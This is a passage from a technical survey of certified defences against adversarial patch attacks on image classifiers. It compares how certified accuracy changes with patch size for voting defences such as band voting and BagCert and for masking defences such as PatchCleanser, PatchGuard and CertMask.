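In their experiments, the position-by-position count raised certified accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10, and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy stayed the same because the classifier was unchanged, and certification took no noticeable extra time. Results for band voting are similar. CostCert's count for the single top label also works position by position. With 19-pixel bands and a ViT-B, it certified 46.1%, 41.0% and 37.0% at the three standard patch sizes, compared with 43.8%, 38.3% and 34.3% for the $2\Delta$ rule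 in the earlier table. Part of this gain may come from CostCert's network, because its clean accuracy was also a point higher.

The more precise count cannot extend the curve to larger patches, though. When all $n$ votes agree, the remaining lead $n-\Delta$ must still exceed $\Delta$, which gives the same limit on patch size as before. The more precise count raises certified accuracy at smaller patch sizes, on images where the vote is divided.

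### Small windows in place of bands

Clipped BagNet, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, was among the first defences to count this way. It gets its votes by running one network once over the whole image. Each local output of a convolutional network depends only on a square window of pixels, its receptive field. In ResNet-50 this window is 483 pixels wide, larger than the image, so a patch anywhere can affect almost every output. BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50 with windows only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

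Small windows limit how many outputs a patch can reach, but a single extreme value could still dominate the average. Clipped BagNet therefore limits every local score to a fixed range before adding the scores up. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which uses the same idea to protect object detectors, calculates the lowest total a label can have under attack by setting the scores within the patch's reach to zero and adding up the rest. It calculates the highest total a rival label can have by setting those scores to the top of the range instead.

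The receptive field then plays the part of the band width. If it is $r$ pixels wide and there is one output per pixel, a patch reaches

$$\Delta = (p+r-1)^2$$

of the $n^2$ outputs. With bands, the number of votes at risk grows in proportion to the patch side, but here it grows with the square, so each extra pixel costs more than the last. The size limit comes from $2\Delta < n^2$, or $p+r-1 < n/\sqrt2$. These are the values for the five receptive fields that Metzen and Yatsura tried on CIFAR-10:

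| Receptive field | Votes at risk from a 5 × 5 patch (of 1,024) | Share | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81 | 8% | 18 |
| 7 | 121 | 12% | 16 |
| 9 | 169 | 17% | 14 |
| 11 | 225 | 22% | 12 |
| 13 | 289 | 28% | 10 |

A smaller field puts fewer votes at risk, but each vote then uses less of the image and is less reliable. Metzen and Yatsura's best model had a field of 7 pixels, with 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches.

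A defence with a higher size limit can still certify fewer images at smaller patch sizes. On ImageNet, BagCert uses a field of 17 pixels, which gives it a size limit of around 140 pixels, compared with 93 for 19-pixel bands. But at a patch size of 32 pixels, BagCert certifies only 22.9% of images, while band voting with ViT-B certifies 38.3%. The size limit is calculated for unanimous votes, and the votes from 17-pixel windows are seldom close to unanimous on an ImageNet photograph.

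A defence that uses the more precise count can still lose certified accuracy quickly as the patch grows. On ImageNet, Clipped BagNet falls from 13.4% at 23 pixels to 7.1% at 32 and 3.1% at 39, losing more than three quarters of its certified accuracy. Levine and Feizi's method, which uses the cruder count, falls from 17.7% to 14.0% and 11.2% at the same sizes. Clipped BagNet probably falls faster because it adds clipping to a network only after ordinary training. An attacker can push every score within reach to the end of its range, while the scores of a clean image are mostly somewhere in the middle, so the right label's lead is small compared with what the attacker can add.

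BagCert deals with this in two ways. Each local output is 0 or 1 for each label, so an untouched vote counts for as much as an attacked one. Training also rewards larger leads, up to a chosen share $M$ of all the votes. $M$ determines how far to the right training pushes the curve. A lead of half the votes ($M=0.5$, the value in BagCert's best model) withstands a patch that reaches a quarter of them, or 256 of 1,024. This is a 16 × 16 block of outputs, which with a 7-pixel field corresponds to a 10-pixel patch. The measurements are consistent with this. One trained model, tested at every patch size without retraining, was close to the best of the BagCert models throughout and still certified a useful share of images at 10 × 10. Lower values of $M$ generally gave higher clean accuracy.

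### Certified accuracy and an actual attack

All these counts treat a vote as lost if the patch touches its band or window. Metzen and Yatsura checked how realistic this is by attacking their CIFAR-10 models with 5 × 5 patches. For each image, they picked the patch position and rival label that gave the correct label the smallest lead among the untouched votes, then optimised the patch's pixels in 100 steps.

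Across their models, accuracy under this attack rose and fell with clean accuracy but had no clear relation to certified accuracy. The models that did best under attack had somewhat larger receptive fields than those with the best certificates. Their explanation is that a patch easily flips a window's vote when it covers part of the window near the middle, but much less easily when it only overlaps the edge. With a larger receptive field, more of the windows the patch touches are overlapped only at the edge, but the proof counts every touched window as lost.

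Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, found the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-50, where a patch lies within the receptive field of most outputs. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with patches covering 3% of the area. The share of wrong local predictions rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, which left about 40% as many correct ones as before. A count based on receptive fields would treat nearly all the original correct predictions as lost. They note that an output depends far more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges. The classifier still mislabelled 99.9% of the attacked images, because it averages its outputs and a few extreme values were enough to decide the result.

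Neither experiment measures exactly how loose the certificates are. Metzen and Yatsura tried one position and one rival label per image, so a more thorough attack would probably succeed more often. But the mismatch between the two rankings is a good reason not to treat a voting curve as a direct measure of how easily a model can be fooled. A steep curve can mean that larger patches defeat the model, or that the proof treats as lost many votes that no patch could change.

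Two checks help to separate these explanations. If certifying the same model again with the position-by-position count raises the curve, the difference was due to the proof. If the curve falls steeply just before the size limit, as with the 11-pixel bands on CIFAR-10, it would fall there however robust the network was. If neither applies, the remaining test is to attack the same model at several patch sizes. The model is fragile if its accuracy under attack falls as fast as its certified accuracy. If accuracy under attack stays high, either the proof is loose or the attack is weak, and only a tighter proof or a stronger attack can show which.

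## How certified accuracy falls in masking defences

Masking defences work because a classifier receives only genuine pixels when a mask hides the whole patch. It is hard to tell which mask does this, because the attacker controls the predictions under the others. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masking to identify it. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that give an image several labels, still called it the state of the art for single-label classifiers. The shape of PatchCleanser's curve depends on how large the masks must be for a given patch, and on how often the classifier is still right when two masks are applied to the image.

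### Two rounds of masking

The defence starts from a covering mask set, a set of masks such that every allowed patch lies wholly under at least one. PatchCleanser places square masks on a grid, $k$ along each axis, and by default uses 6 × 6 = 36. It then does the following:

1. Apply each mask on its own and record the 36 labels. If they all agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every mask in the set to it in turn. If all the resulting labels match the first mask's label, return it.
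3. If no label passes this test, return the majority label from the first round.

An image gets a certificate if the undefended classifier $f$ labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks:

$$f(x\odot M_i\odot M_j)=y\quad\text{for all } i,j$$

A pair can use the same mask twice, so the condition includes the single masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs.

To see why this is enough, suppose the condition holds and an attacker adds a patch. Some mask $H$ hides the whole patch.

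1. Under $H$, the patched image and the clean image are identical. The classifier is therefore right under $H$ alone and under $H$ together with any other mask.
2. If all the first-round labels agree, they agree with the label under $H$, which is right.
3. Suppose another mask gives a wrong label. When the defence adds $H$ to it, the patch disappears and the classifier gives the right label. The wrong label therefore fails the second-round test.
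4. If the majority label were wrong, $H$ would be in the minority and its label would pass the second-round test. The defence would then return the right label before it reached the majority rule.

An image loses its certificate if even one of the 666 predictions is wrong. Clean accuracy is much less sensitive to wrong predictions, because the defence usually falls back on the majority label when predictions disagree. Xiang and colleagues also describe a faster variant, challenger masking, which runs pairwise contests between masks that give different labels. It is certified under the same condition, so its certified-accuracy curve is identical, but it accepts minority labels more easily and has lower clean accuracy.

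The condition cannot certify an image that already carries a successful patch, even if it uses the classifier's prediction in place of the true label. Zhou and colleagues prove that the mask hiding the patch restores the original label, so the masked predictions can't all match the wrong prediction. Their defence, MRCert, requires agreement under any three masks for a clean image, and under some first mask combined with any three more for an attacked one.

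Hiding more of the image should make a robustness curve steeper. As the patch grows from 16 to 32 pixels, MRCert loses more than a point of certified accuracy per pixel, while PatchCleanser loses about half a point. The two results come from different experiments, so the extra mask may explain only part of the difference.

### How large the masks have to be

A separate mask for every patch position would mean tens of thousands of masks. PatchCleanser instead uses larger masks and moves them across the image in steps of $s$ pixels, the stride. Along one axis, the first mask covers pixels 0 to $m-1$ and the second starts at pixel $s$. A patch that sticks out beyond the first mask must start at pixel $m-p+1$ or later. The second mask catches it if $s \le m-p+1$, so the mask side $m$ must be at least $p+s-1$. For $k$ masks per axis, this gives

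$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

These are the values for 224-pixel images and $k=6$, with the certified accuracies that Xiang and colleagues report for their vision transformer on ImageNet:

| Patch side | Stride | Mask side | Patch's share of image | Mask's share of image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 34 | 56 | 1.1% | 6.3% | 66.4% |
| 32 | 33 | 64 | 2.0% | 8.2% | 62.1% |
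| 39 | 31 | 69 | 3.0% | 9.5% | 59.0% |
| 64 | 27 | 90 | 8.2% | 16.1% | 46.1% |
| 112 | 19 | 130 | 25.0% | 33.7% | 20.5% |

From 32 to 112 pixels, the patch's area grows about 12 times but the mask's area only about 4 times. Ignoring the rounding, the mask side is roughly

$$m\approx\tfrac56\,p+37$$

The constant comes from the stride. Even a one-pixel patch needs a 38-pixel mask, because six masks per axis have to span the whole image. For small patches, most of the mask's width covers the distance to the next mask, so a somewhat larger patch needs only a slightly larger mask.

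This is why the curve falls slowly at first. As the patch grows from 23 to 39 pixels, its area nearly triples but the mask's area grows by only half, and PatchCleanser loses 7.4 points, a ninth of its certified accuracy. Over the same range, band voting with ViT-B loses 9.5 points, more than a fifth of its certified accuracy.

The cost of the large masks shows up in the height of the curve instead. Certified accuracy falls by 0.5 to 0.65 points for each extra pixel of mask side, at every stage of the sweep. Extending that trend back to a one-pixel patch gives a certified accuracy of about 76%, compared with a clean accuracy of 84%. So the defence probably gives up around eight points before the patch has any real size. (More masks would reduce this overhead, but they take more computing time.)

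### Large patches

For a 112-pixel patch, the defence certifies only a fifth of the images, yet its clean accuracy is still above 80%. At this patch size, one mask hides a third of the image. The classifier usually still labels the image correctly, so the majority label is usually right. But a certificate also requires the correct label under two masks in opposite corners, which together hide 65% of the image.

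Clean accuracy falls to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes, when the patch is 192 pixels wide. The masks are then 197 pixels wide, and every one of them hides the same central square of 170 × 170 pixels. The masks begin to share a hidden central square at a patch width of 91 pixels, when they become wider than half the image. At a patch width of 112 pixels, that square is 36 pixels wide.

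Masking defences have no patch size limit like the one that brings a voting defence's certified accuracy to zero. A square mask smaller than the image can cover at most one of the image's four corners, so two masks always leave some pixels visible and a certificate remains possible in principle. In the same comparison, two older voting defences, Levine and Feizi's method and Clipped BagNet, fall to zero certified accuracy by a patch size of 96 pixels. Linear interpolation between PatchCleanser's results at neighbouring sizes gives it a certified accuracy of about 29% at 96 pixels.

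The results above form a retuned-defence curve, because Xiang and colleagues fitted new masks for each patch size. With a fixed mask set, the curve stays flat and then drops to zero. The certificate depends only on the predictions under the masks, so the same images are certified at every patch size the masks cover. With 64-pixel masks, certified accuracy is 62.1% at every size up to 32 pixels and zero at 33.

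The drop comes from a single column of pixels. A 33-pixel patch can occupy columns 32 to 64, but the first mask ends at column 63 and the second begins at column 33, so each leaves one column of the patch showing. The proof requires a mask that hides the whole patch, even though one column may well be too little to fool the classifier.

### PatchGuard's window

PatchGuard also works by masking, but it masks the network's local outputs instead of the image. Its main version uses BagNet-17, which produces a 26 × 26 grid of outputs from a 224-pixel image. Each output depends on a square of pixels $r=17$ wide, and neighbouring squares are $t=8$ pixels apart. Along each axis, a patch can therefore reach at most

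$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{t}\right\rceil$$

outputs. This is the same count as for spaced-out bands in a voting defence, here applied to both axes. PatchGuard removes a window of $w\times w$ outputs.

For each label, the defence sets negative scores to zero, finds the window with the highest total, deletes that window and adds up the remaining scores. It then predicts the label with the highest remaining total.

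To make a wrong label win, an attacker has to raise that label's scores inside the patch's window. The defence deletes the window with the highest total for that label, which is either the patch's window or one whose total is at least as high. The wrong label therefore ends up with no more than its clean total outside the patch's window, even if the two windows overlap.

The attacker can set the true label's scores inside the patch's window to zero, and the defence then deletes that label's highest-scoring remaining window. An image is certified if, for every patch position, the true label's total after both losses is at least as high as every rival's upper limit. As in PatchCleanser, the prediction has to stay correct after two regions are lost, although the patch affects only one.

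Because $w$ is a whole number, one window covers a range of patch sizes. The accuracies below are the ImageNet results from Xiang and colleagues' PatchGuard paper for patches of 23, 32 and 39 pixels.

| Window | Patch sides that need it | Share of outputs removed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 17–24 | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| 6 × 6 | 25–32 | 5.3% | 26.0% |
| 7 × 7 | 33–40 | 7.2% | 19.7% |

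If the network stays the same and only the window changes, certified accuracy falls in steps as the patch grows. Here it drops 6.3 points every 8 pixels. The 32-pixel result is at the end of its step, so one more pixel lowers certified accuracy to 19.7%. A straight line between the standard sizes would not show this sudden drop.

The argument fails as soon as the patch can reach more outputs than the window removes. With a 6 × 6 window and a 33-pixel patch, the attacker can influence a 7 × 7 block, and at least 13 of those outputs stay in the total. PatchGuard sets no upper limit on a score, so even one remaining output could decide the result. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* therefore warns in its table of published results that each PatchGuard figure belongs to a separate model, which has a certified accuracy of 0% against any larger patch.

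As the patch grows towards the design size, the certified accuracy of a fixed PatchGuard defence falls gradually, whereas that of a fixed PatchCleanser defence stays constant. On ImageNette, PatchGuard with a 7 × 7 window certifies 87.1% of images at 23 pixels, 85.3% at 32 and 83.0% at 39, but none above 40. The gradual fall comes from a refinement of PatchGuard's proof, which accounts for the fact that deleting a window larger than the patch needs also removes some of the wrong label's genuine score.

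PatchGuard still certifies 50.7% of ImageNette images when its window is refitted for a 96-pixel patch, even though that window removes 196 of the 676 outputs. At 192 pixels the formula gives $w=26$, so the window covers the entire grid and the defence can do no better than chance.

### CertMask's coverage condition

CertMask, published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, replaces the second round of masking with more masks in the first. In their abstract, Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

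A mask of side $m$ fully hides a patch of side $p$ if the patch's centre lies in the middle $m-p$ pixels of the mask along each axis. Laying these middle squares edge to edge over the image hides every possible patch at least once. CertMask requires every patch to lie under several masks, say $c=a\times b$ of them, and therefore packs the masks $a$ times as densely along one axis and $b$ times along the other. The number of masks is

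$$N=\left\lceil\frac{a\,n}{m-p}\right\rceil\left\lceil\frac{b\,n}{m-p}\right\rceil$$

The 13.4-point gain is for a vision transformer on ImageNet with 2% patches, where Lyu and colleagues used 48-pixel masks and sixfold coverage ($3\times2$). With $m-p=16$, the formula gives $42\times28=1{,}176$ masks and as many predictions per image, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666 predictions. CertMask's predictions grow in proportion to the number of masks and PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number, but CertMask uses so many more masks here that it needs more predictions. The gap is larger with 3% patches, at 15.0 points for the same network and 18.5 for a ResNet.

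CertMask's voting rule still lacks a proof, and two other results suggest that its reported figures are for something weaker than certified accuracy. For 2% patches on ImageNet, CertMask's 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for a defence that checks only single masks and guarantees only an alert. CertMask's figure also rises as mask coverage decreases. Against 3% patches, it is 74.0% with sixfold coverage and 78.6% when each patch is guaranteed to lie under only one mask. With that single coverage, a label that appears just once can win when the predictions disagree, and an attacker could easily make that happen.

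The patch-size sweep also conflicts with a test of mask sizes. Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask still certifies about 66.8% of images at 130 pixels, while PatchCleanser falls to nearly zero, although extending PatchCleanser's published curve in a straight line from 112 pixels would give about 11%. Hiding a 130-pixel patch takes masks wider than 130 pixels. But in the mask-size test, with the same network and sixfold coverage, CertMask had already fallen to 62% with 120-pixel masks, and larger masks should do worse. This may be because the masks didn't grow with the patch during the sweep. In that case no mask would hide the larger patches, and the flat curve would be meaningless.

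### Small symbols under large masks

The mask formulas determine how much of the image is hidden, but the loss of accuracy depends on what the masks cover. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser generally certifies more images when the object is large. Results also vary greatly between classes. PatchCleanser certifies every hamster image in their test set, but only 4% of the images of screens and of the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed that resembles several other ImageNet classes.

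A patch that hides the entire object leaves any defence little information for identifying it. Masks can hide larger objects too. The masks for a 32-pixel patch are 64 pixels wide, so an image of an object 50 pixels wide can lose its certificate even though no allowed patch could cover the object.

The effect is extreme when the class depends on a small symbol at the centre of the image. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs, each centred on one digit. Xiang and colleagues enlarged its images to 224 pixels, where a 35-pixel patch needs masks 66 pixels wide. With a normally trained ResNet, the defence classified 96.6% of the clean images correctly but certified only 0.9%. Training with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the images, raised certified accuracy to 65.3% and slightly improved clean accuracy. On ImageNet, where objects are larger and more varied, Cutout raised certified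 accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0% for the same kind of network, and only from 59.4% to 62.1% for a vision transformer.

Masks can also hide the part of a traffic sign that identifies it. The November 2026 study *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* applied PatchCleanser to GTSRB, a set of German road-sign photographs in 43 classes. On 32-pixel images with 5-pixel patches, each of the 36 masks is 9 pixels wide and hides 7.9% of the picture. A normally trained network misclassifies about 3% of images when a single mask is at the border, but 50–59% when it is one of the four over the centre. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike without their digits, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit images.

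As a remedy, the study trains the network on images covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, without changing the defence or its proof. Half the time, one mask of the pair comes from the central 4 × 4 block of the grid, and otherwise both are random.

| Network | Certified, normal training | Certified, mask-aware training | Clean accuracy with defence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, 32 px | 1.7% | 53.5% | 93.8%, 93.2% |
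| ResNet-50, 128 px | 4.8% | 60.0% | 96.1%, 93.7% |

The researchers trained each network only once and tested 2,000 images, but gains of more than 50 points are far too large to be sampling noise. The choice of baseline matters more, because they call the normally trained version "original PatchCleanser", although Xiang and colleagues train with Cutout by default. On SVHN, Cutout alone added 64 points, so much of the gain on traffic signs may come from training on any masked images, rather than from using the defence's own masks or favouring the centre. A comparison with Cutout would have shown whether it does.

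It is also unclear what the retrained networks rely on when a mask hides the symbol. They may use the sign's surroundings or fragments of digits at the mask's edge. The certificates are valid for the test images either way, but the surroundings may be less reliable clues on other roads.

The study tested only one patch size relative to the image, so it gives one point on each curve. For the normally trained network, certified accuracy would probably be low even for the smallest patches. Under the mask formula, a one-pixel patch on a 32-pixel image needs 6-pixel masks, and two of those side by side can still cover much of the number on a speed limit sign.

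## Deciding what may change as the patch grows

PatchCleanser's ImageNet curve is a retuned-defence curve, because Xiang and colleagues refitted the masks for every patch size. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* instead reports a fixed-defence curve for band voting with ViT-B, certifying a single network with 19-pixel bands at every patch size.

Let $C_d(p)$ be the certified accuracy against patches of side $p$ for a defence with design size $d$. A fixed-defence curve keeps $d$ constant and varies $p$, so it shows what one installed system guarantees. A retuned-defence curve plots $C_p(p)$, the certified accuracy a method can reach when the defender knows the patch size in advance.

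The curve a paper reports usually depends on where the patch size enters the method. A voting defence counts votes the same way for every patch size and uses the size only in the proof, so one set of votes gives the whole fixed-defence curve without running the network again. A masking defence uses the mask size to make its prediction, so a new design size means a new defence. PatchGuard belongs with the masking defences here because each of its published figures comes from a separate model.

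### One patch size, several answers

Against a 32-pixel patch, PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images if its design size is 32 pixels, 46.1% if it is 64 and 20.5% if it is 112. Band voting with ViT-B, which has no design size, certifies 38.3%. For the same attack patch, PatchCleanser can therefore be 24 points ahead of band voting or 18 points behind, depending on its design size.

The fixed-defence curves look like this:

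| Patch side | PatchCleanser, design size 32 | PatchCleanser, design size 64 | PatchCleanser, design size 112 | Band voting, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 62.1% | 46.1% | 20.5% | 43.8% |
| 32 | 62.1% | 46.1% | 20.5% | 38.3% |
| 39 | 0 | 46.1% | 20.5% | 34.3% |
| 64 | 0 | 46.1% | 20.5% | about 19% |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 20.5% | about 9% |
| 112 | 0 | 0 | 20.5% | 0 |

(The two approximate figures assume that band voting falls in a straight line from its 39-pixel result to zero just past its size limit of 93 pixels.)

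PatchCleanser's published curve uses only the number at the design size from each of its columns, so no installed system has that curve. Running several copies with different design sizes doesn't produce it, because the defender can't tell from the image how large the patch is. If the 32-pixel and 64-pixel copies disagree, the patch may be small, in which case the 32-pixel copy could be the only one with a guarantee, or it may be large and have fooled the 32-pixel copy.

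The ranking depends on the largest patch the system has to withstand. If that is 32 pixels, PatchCleanser certifies many more images than band voting. Its lead is even larger at 64 pixels, and the version designed for 64 is still ahead against 32-pixel patches. If the system has to withstand 112-pixel patches, only PatchCleanser offers a guarantee, but the version designed for that size certifies fewer images than band voting against every patch smaller than about 61 pixels. Interpolation between the published results puts the two defences level against a 32-pixel patch when PatchCleanser is designed for patches of about 79 pixels.

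Xiang and colleagues plotted PatchCleanser, retuned as the patch grew, on the same axes as two older voting defences with fixed settings, whose certified accuracy reaches zero by 96 pixels. This comparison favours PatchCleanser, but probably not by enough to matter. Levine and Feizi's band voting could certify some images at 96 pixels if the bands were at most 16 pixels wide. At 112 pixels, half the width of the image, a patch touches at least half of the bands however narrow they are, so retuning would not help.

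### Guessing the size too high or too low

Xiang and colleagues tested what happens when the defender overestimates the patch's size. They kept the actual patch at 32 × 32 pixels and configured PatchCleanser for larger and larger ones. Clean accuracy hardly changed, while certified accuracy fell gradually. Even when the estimated area was four times the true area, PatchCleanser did much better than all earlier defences.

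A patch with four times the area has only twice the side length, so this is the 64-pixel design size from the table, where certified accuracy is 46.1%. The best earlier defence in the comparison reached 26.0%. Band voting with ViT-B has since narrowed the lead to about eight points.

Underestimating the patch size is far worse than overestimating it. Near 32 pixels, each extra pixel of design size lowers PatchCleanser's certified accuracy by a little under half a point. If the patch is one pixel larger than the design size, certified accuracy falls from 62.1% to zero. An attacker who knows the defence also knows its design size, and will use a larger patch if nothing prevents it.

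A defender who is unsure of the attacker's limit $L$ can choose the design size that maximises

$$\Pr(L\le d)\times C_d(d)$$

This is the expected share of images with a valid guarantee. Suppose a defender is 90% sure that no patch will exceed 32 pixels and 97% sure that none will exceed 39. The smaller design gives $0.90\times62.1=55.9\%$ and the larger gives $0.97\times59.0=57.2\%$, so the larger is slightly better. At 32 pixels, increasing the design size by one pixel loses about 0.7% of the certified images. The increase is worthwhile if it raises the probability that the masks are large enough by more than 0.7% of its current value.

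### Arguments for each curve

The argument for the fixed-defence curve is that people install one configuration before attackers choose the patch. Retuning the defence at each point on the curve relies on knowing the patch size, which a real defender may not know.

The argument for the retuned curve is that a fixed one depends heavily on an arbitrary setting. PatchCleanser with a design size of 32 pixels has zero certified accuracy at 64, but that doesn't show whether masking can handle 64-pixel patches. The retuned figure, 46.1%, is the useful one for someone who wants to know how the method handles larger patches.

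Xiang and colleagues also point out that other defences need to know the attacker's budget. Many defences against small changes spread over the whole image use training, either verified or based on attacks, that requires a limit on the size of the changes and a way of measuring them. This is a fair reply about training, but a network trained for one limit can still be certified against a somewhat larger one, usually with a gradual loss of certified accuracy. PatchCleanser builds the limit into its prediction procedure, so it loses all certified accuracy once the patch exceeds that limit. Xiang and colleagues list relaxing this requirement as an important problem for future work.

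Knowing the patch size helps some defences more than others. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit for band voting in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, although that was not their main purpose. They counted the votes of one vision transformer with PatchGuard's removal window, refitted for each patch size, and again without any window.

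| ImageNet patch | Certified, with window | Certified, without | Clean, with window | Clean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48.1% | 46.1% | 69.4% | 70.3% |
| 2% | 43.5% | 41.0% | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| 3% | 40.0% | 37.0% | 68.5% | 70.3% |

Knowing the patch size here raises certified accuracy by two to three points and lowers clean accuracy by one to two. On GTSRB, the German road-sign dataset, the window for 2.4% patches raised certified accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.1. Since the window also removes the guarantee against larger patches, the version without it looks like the better choice unless the limit on patch size is firm. PatchCleanser benefits much more from knowing the size. Its certified accuracy is 16 points higher when the defender knows that the patch is 32 pixels wide than when the defender has to allow for 64.

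### Training for one size

Refitting PatchCleanser's masks does not change the network's weights. Some defences change the weights as well, which makes the curve harder to interpret. For example, the interval-bound defence of Chiang and colleagues trains a network against patches of a chosen size. In the CIFAR-10 results that Xiang and colleagues quote, the network trained for 0.4% patches (2 × 2 pixels) has 65.8% clean and 51.9% certified accuracy, while the network trained for 2.4% patches (5 × 5 pixels) has 47.8% clean and 30.8% certified accuracy.

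Certified accuracy falls by 21 points between the two sizes, but clean accuracy, measured on the same unpatched images in both tests, falls by 18. The curve therefore reflects both the difficulty of larger patches and the accuracy the network loses from training against them.

Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so a fixed-defence curve that uses the network trained for 5 × 5 patches can reach at most 47.8% against 2 × 2 patches. The retuned curve is at 51.9% for that size, at least four points higher. Certifying each network at both sizes would show how much of the 21-point fall comes from the difference in training.

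Greedy Cutout, the training method of Saha and colleagues, is an intermediate case. They trained each network with masks sized for a 3% patch, then certified it with masks fitted to 1%, 2% and 3% patches. For each training image, the method tries every mask and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. It then repeats the search for a second mask with the first in place, and the network trains on the image with both masks.

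With 36 masks, this takes 71 predictions per training image, while trying every pair would take 666. The ImageNet results compare it with PatchCleanser's usual training on randomly placed masks:

| Network and training | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch | Fall from 1% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, random masks | 65.2% | 61.2% | 58.1% | 7.1 |
| ViT, Greedy Cutout | 65.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% | 3.3 |
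| ResNet, random masks | 59.2% | 54.3% | 50.9% | 8.3 |
| ResNet, Greedy Cutout | 63.9% | 58.9% | 56.6% | 7.3 |
| ConvNeXt, random masks | 63.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt, Greedy Cutout | 66.5% | 61.8% | 59.4% | 7.1 |

For the vision transformer, the gain is 4.2 points at the size used in training and only 0.4 at the smallest size, so its curve is much flatter. The difference could be partly because the training masks were too large for the 1% test. But the other two networks, including ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design), gained more than three points at every size, so training for large patches can also help against small ones. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points for the vision transformer, and by about the same or less for the others.

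The version in the table is called Multi-size Greedy Cutout, where "multi-size" refers to the masks, not the patch. It uses two sets of masks for the same 3% patch, nine that are 100 pixels wide and 36 that are 69 pixels wide. The method finds the worst large mask and then checks only the four small masks that together cover it, which reduces the search to about 26 predictions.

On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a vision transformer certified more images when its training included the masks used for certification. Trained only on the larger masks, it certified 62.5% of images with the nine-mask set and 73.8% with the 36-mask set. Trained only on the smaller masks, it certified 60.6% and 77.9%. Training on both gave 63.3% and 76.8%, which is 0.8 points above and 1.1 points below the results from training only on the matching masks. One network could probably serve several design sizes in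 the same way, but Saha and colleagues didn't train on masks for several patch sizes, which would test this directly.

### The network inside the defence

Comparisons between papers often change the network along with the defence. For band voting, *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* makes it possible to separate the two, because the bands and the proof stay the same:

| Network voting on 19-pixel bands | Certified at 32 px |
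|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original result | 14.0% |
| ResNet-50, better choice of when to stop training | 18.3% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2, a larger convolutional network | 28.1% |
| ViT-S, similar in size to ResNet-50 | 31.6% |
| ViT-B, similar in size to the wide ResNet | 38.3% |

Certified accuracy nearly tripled without any improvement in the proof. Choosing a better time to stop training alone added 4.3 points, more than PatchGuard's window adds in the experiment above. The choice of network also changes the shape of the curve. As the patch grows from 23 to 39 pixels, ViT-B loses more points than the original ResNet-50 (9.5 against 6.5) but keeps a larger share of its certified accuracy (78% against 63%).

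A good method can look weak when it is tested with an old network. PatchGuard's published certified accuracy at 32 pixels is 26.0%, 12 points below band voting with ViT-B. When Zhou, Wang and colleagues reran PatchGuard with a vision transformer, it certified 43.5%, more than band voting did in their own test (41.0%) or in the earlier paper (38.3%).

The new network contributed more than the 17.5 points between 26.0% and 43.5%, because the original result used BagNet and its small square windows, while the rerun used column bands. PatchGuard's original version with column bands certified 15.7%, so the like-for-like gain is 27.8 points. Xiang and colleagues list plain band voting at 14.0% in the same comparison, so PatchGuard's window added 1.7 points with the old network and 2.5 with the new one. Nearly all the progress therefore came from the network.

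PatchCleanser's certified accuracy depends less on the network than band voting's does. It rises nine points, from 53.0% with a ResNet to 62.1% with a vision transformer, while band voting gains 20 points from a similar change. Band voting probably gains more because a 19-pixel band leaves less than a tenth of the image visible, and vision transformers are particularly good at classifying images that are mostly blank. PatchCleanser's two masks for a 32-pixel patch leave at least 84% of the image visible. The size of PatchCleanser's lead over band voting therefore depends on the network used, and is about 35 points with ResNets and 24 with vision transformers.

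Models with the same architecture can still differ in their training data. *PatchCURE* notes that PatchCleanser's original results used a network with extra pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger set of labelled photographs. Without that pretraining, PatchCleanser certifies 61.1% at 32 pixels, with 82.5% clean accuracy instead of 83.9%. This difference is small but large enough to decide a comparison between two close variants.

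### Computation

PatchCleanser can also reach higher certified accuracy by using more computing time. On 5,000 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches, Xiang and colleagues varied the number of masks from 4 to 36. The fastest version took 78.8 milliseconds per image and certified 44.3%. The slowest took 672.4 milliseconds and certified 62.2%. Clean accuracy rose only from 82.7% to 83.8%.

With four masks, each has to be 128 pixels wide, and two in opposite corners hide 63% of the image. With 36 masks, a pair never hides more than 16%. The gain levels off as the number of masks increases, because a mask can't be smaller than the patch.

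Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks at every patch size in their sweep, which keeps computation roughly equal along the curve. This choice slightly helps the defence at large sizes, because a larger patch has fewer possible positions and the same number of masks can sit closer together. Each mask is therefore only 18 pixels wider than the patch at a design size of 112 pixels, compared with 32 pixels wider at a design size of 32. Keeping the spacing constant instead would take fewer masks and less computation for large patches, but the curve would be steeper.

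PatchCURE can trade robustness for speed over a much wider range. It splits a network in two. The first part runs once and produces a grid of features, each of which depends on only a limited region of the image, so a patch can corrupt only some of them. PatchCURE then applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to the features. Only the second part of the network has to run again for each mask, so a later split leaves less computation to repeat.

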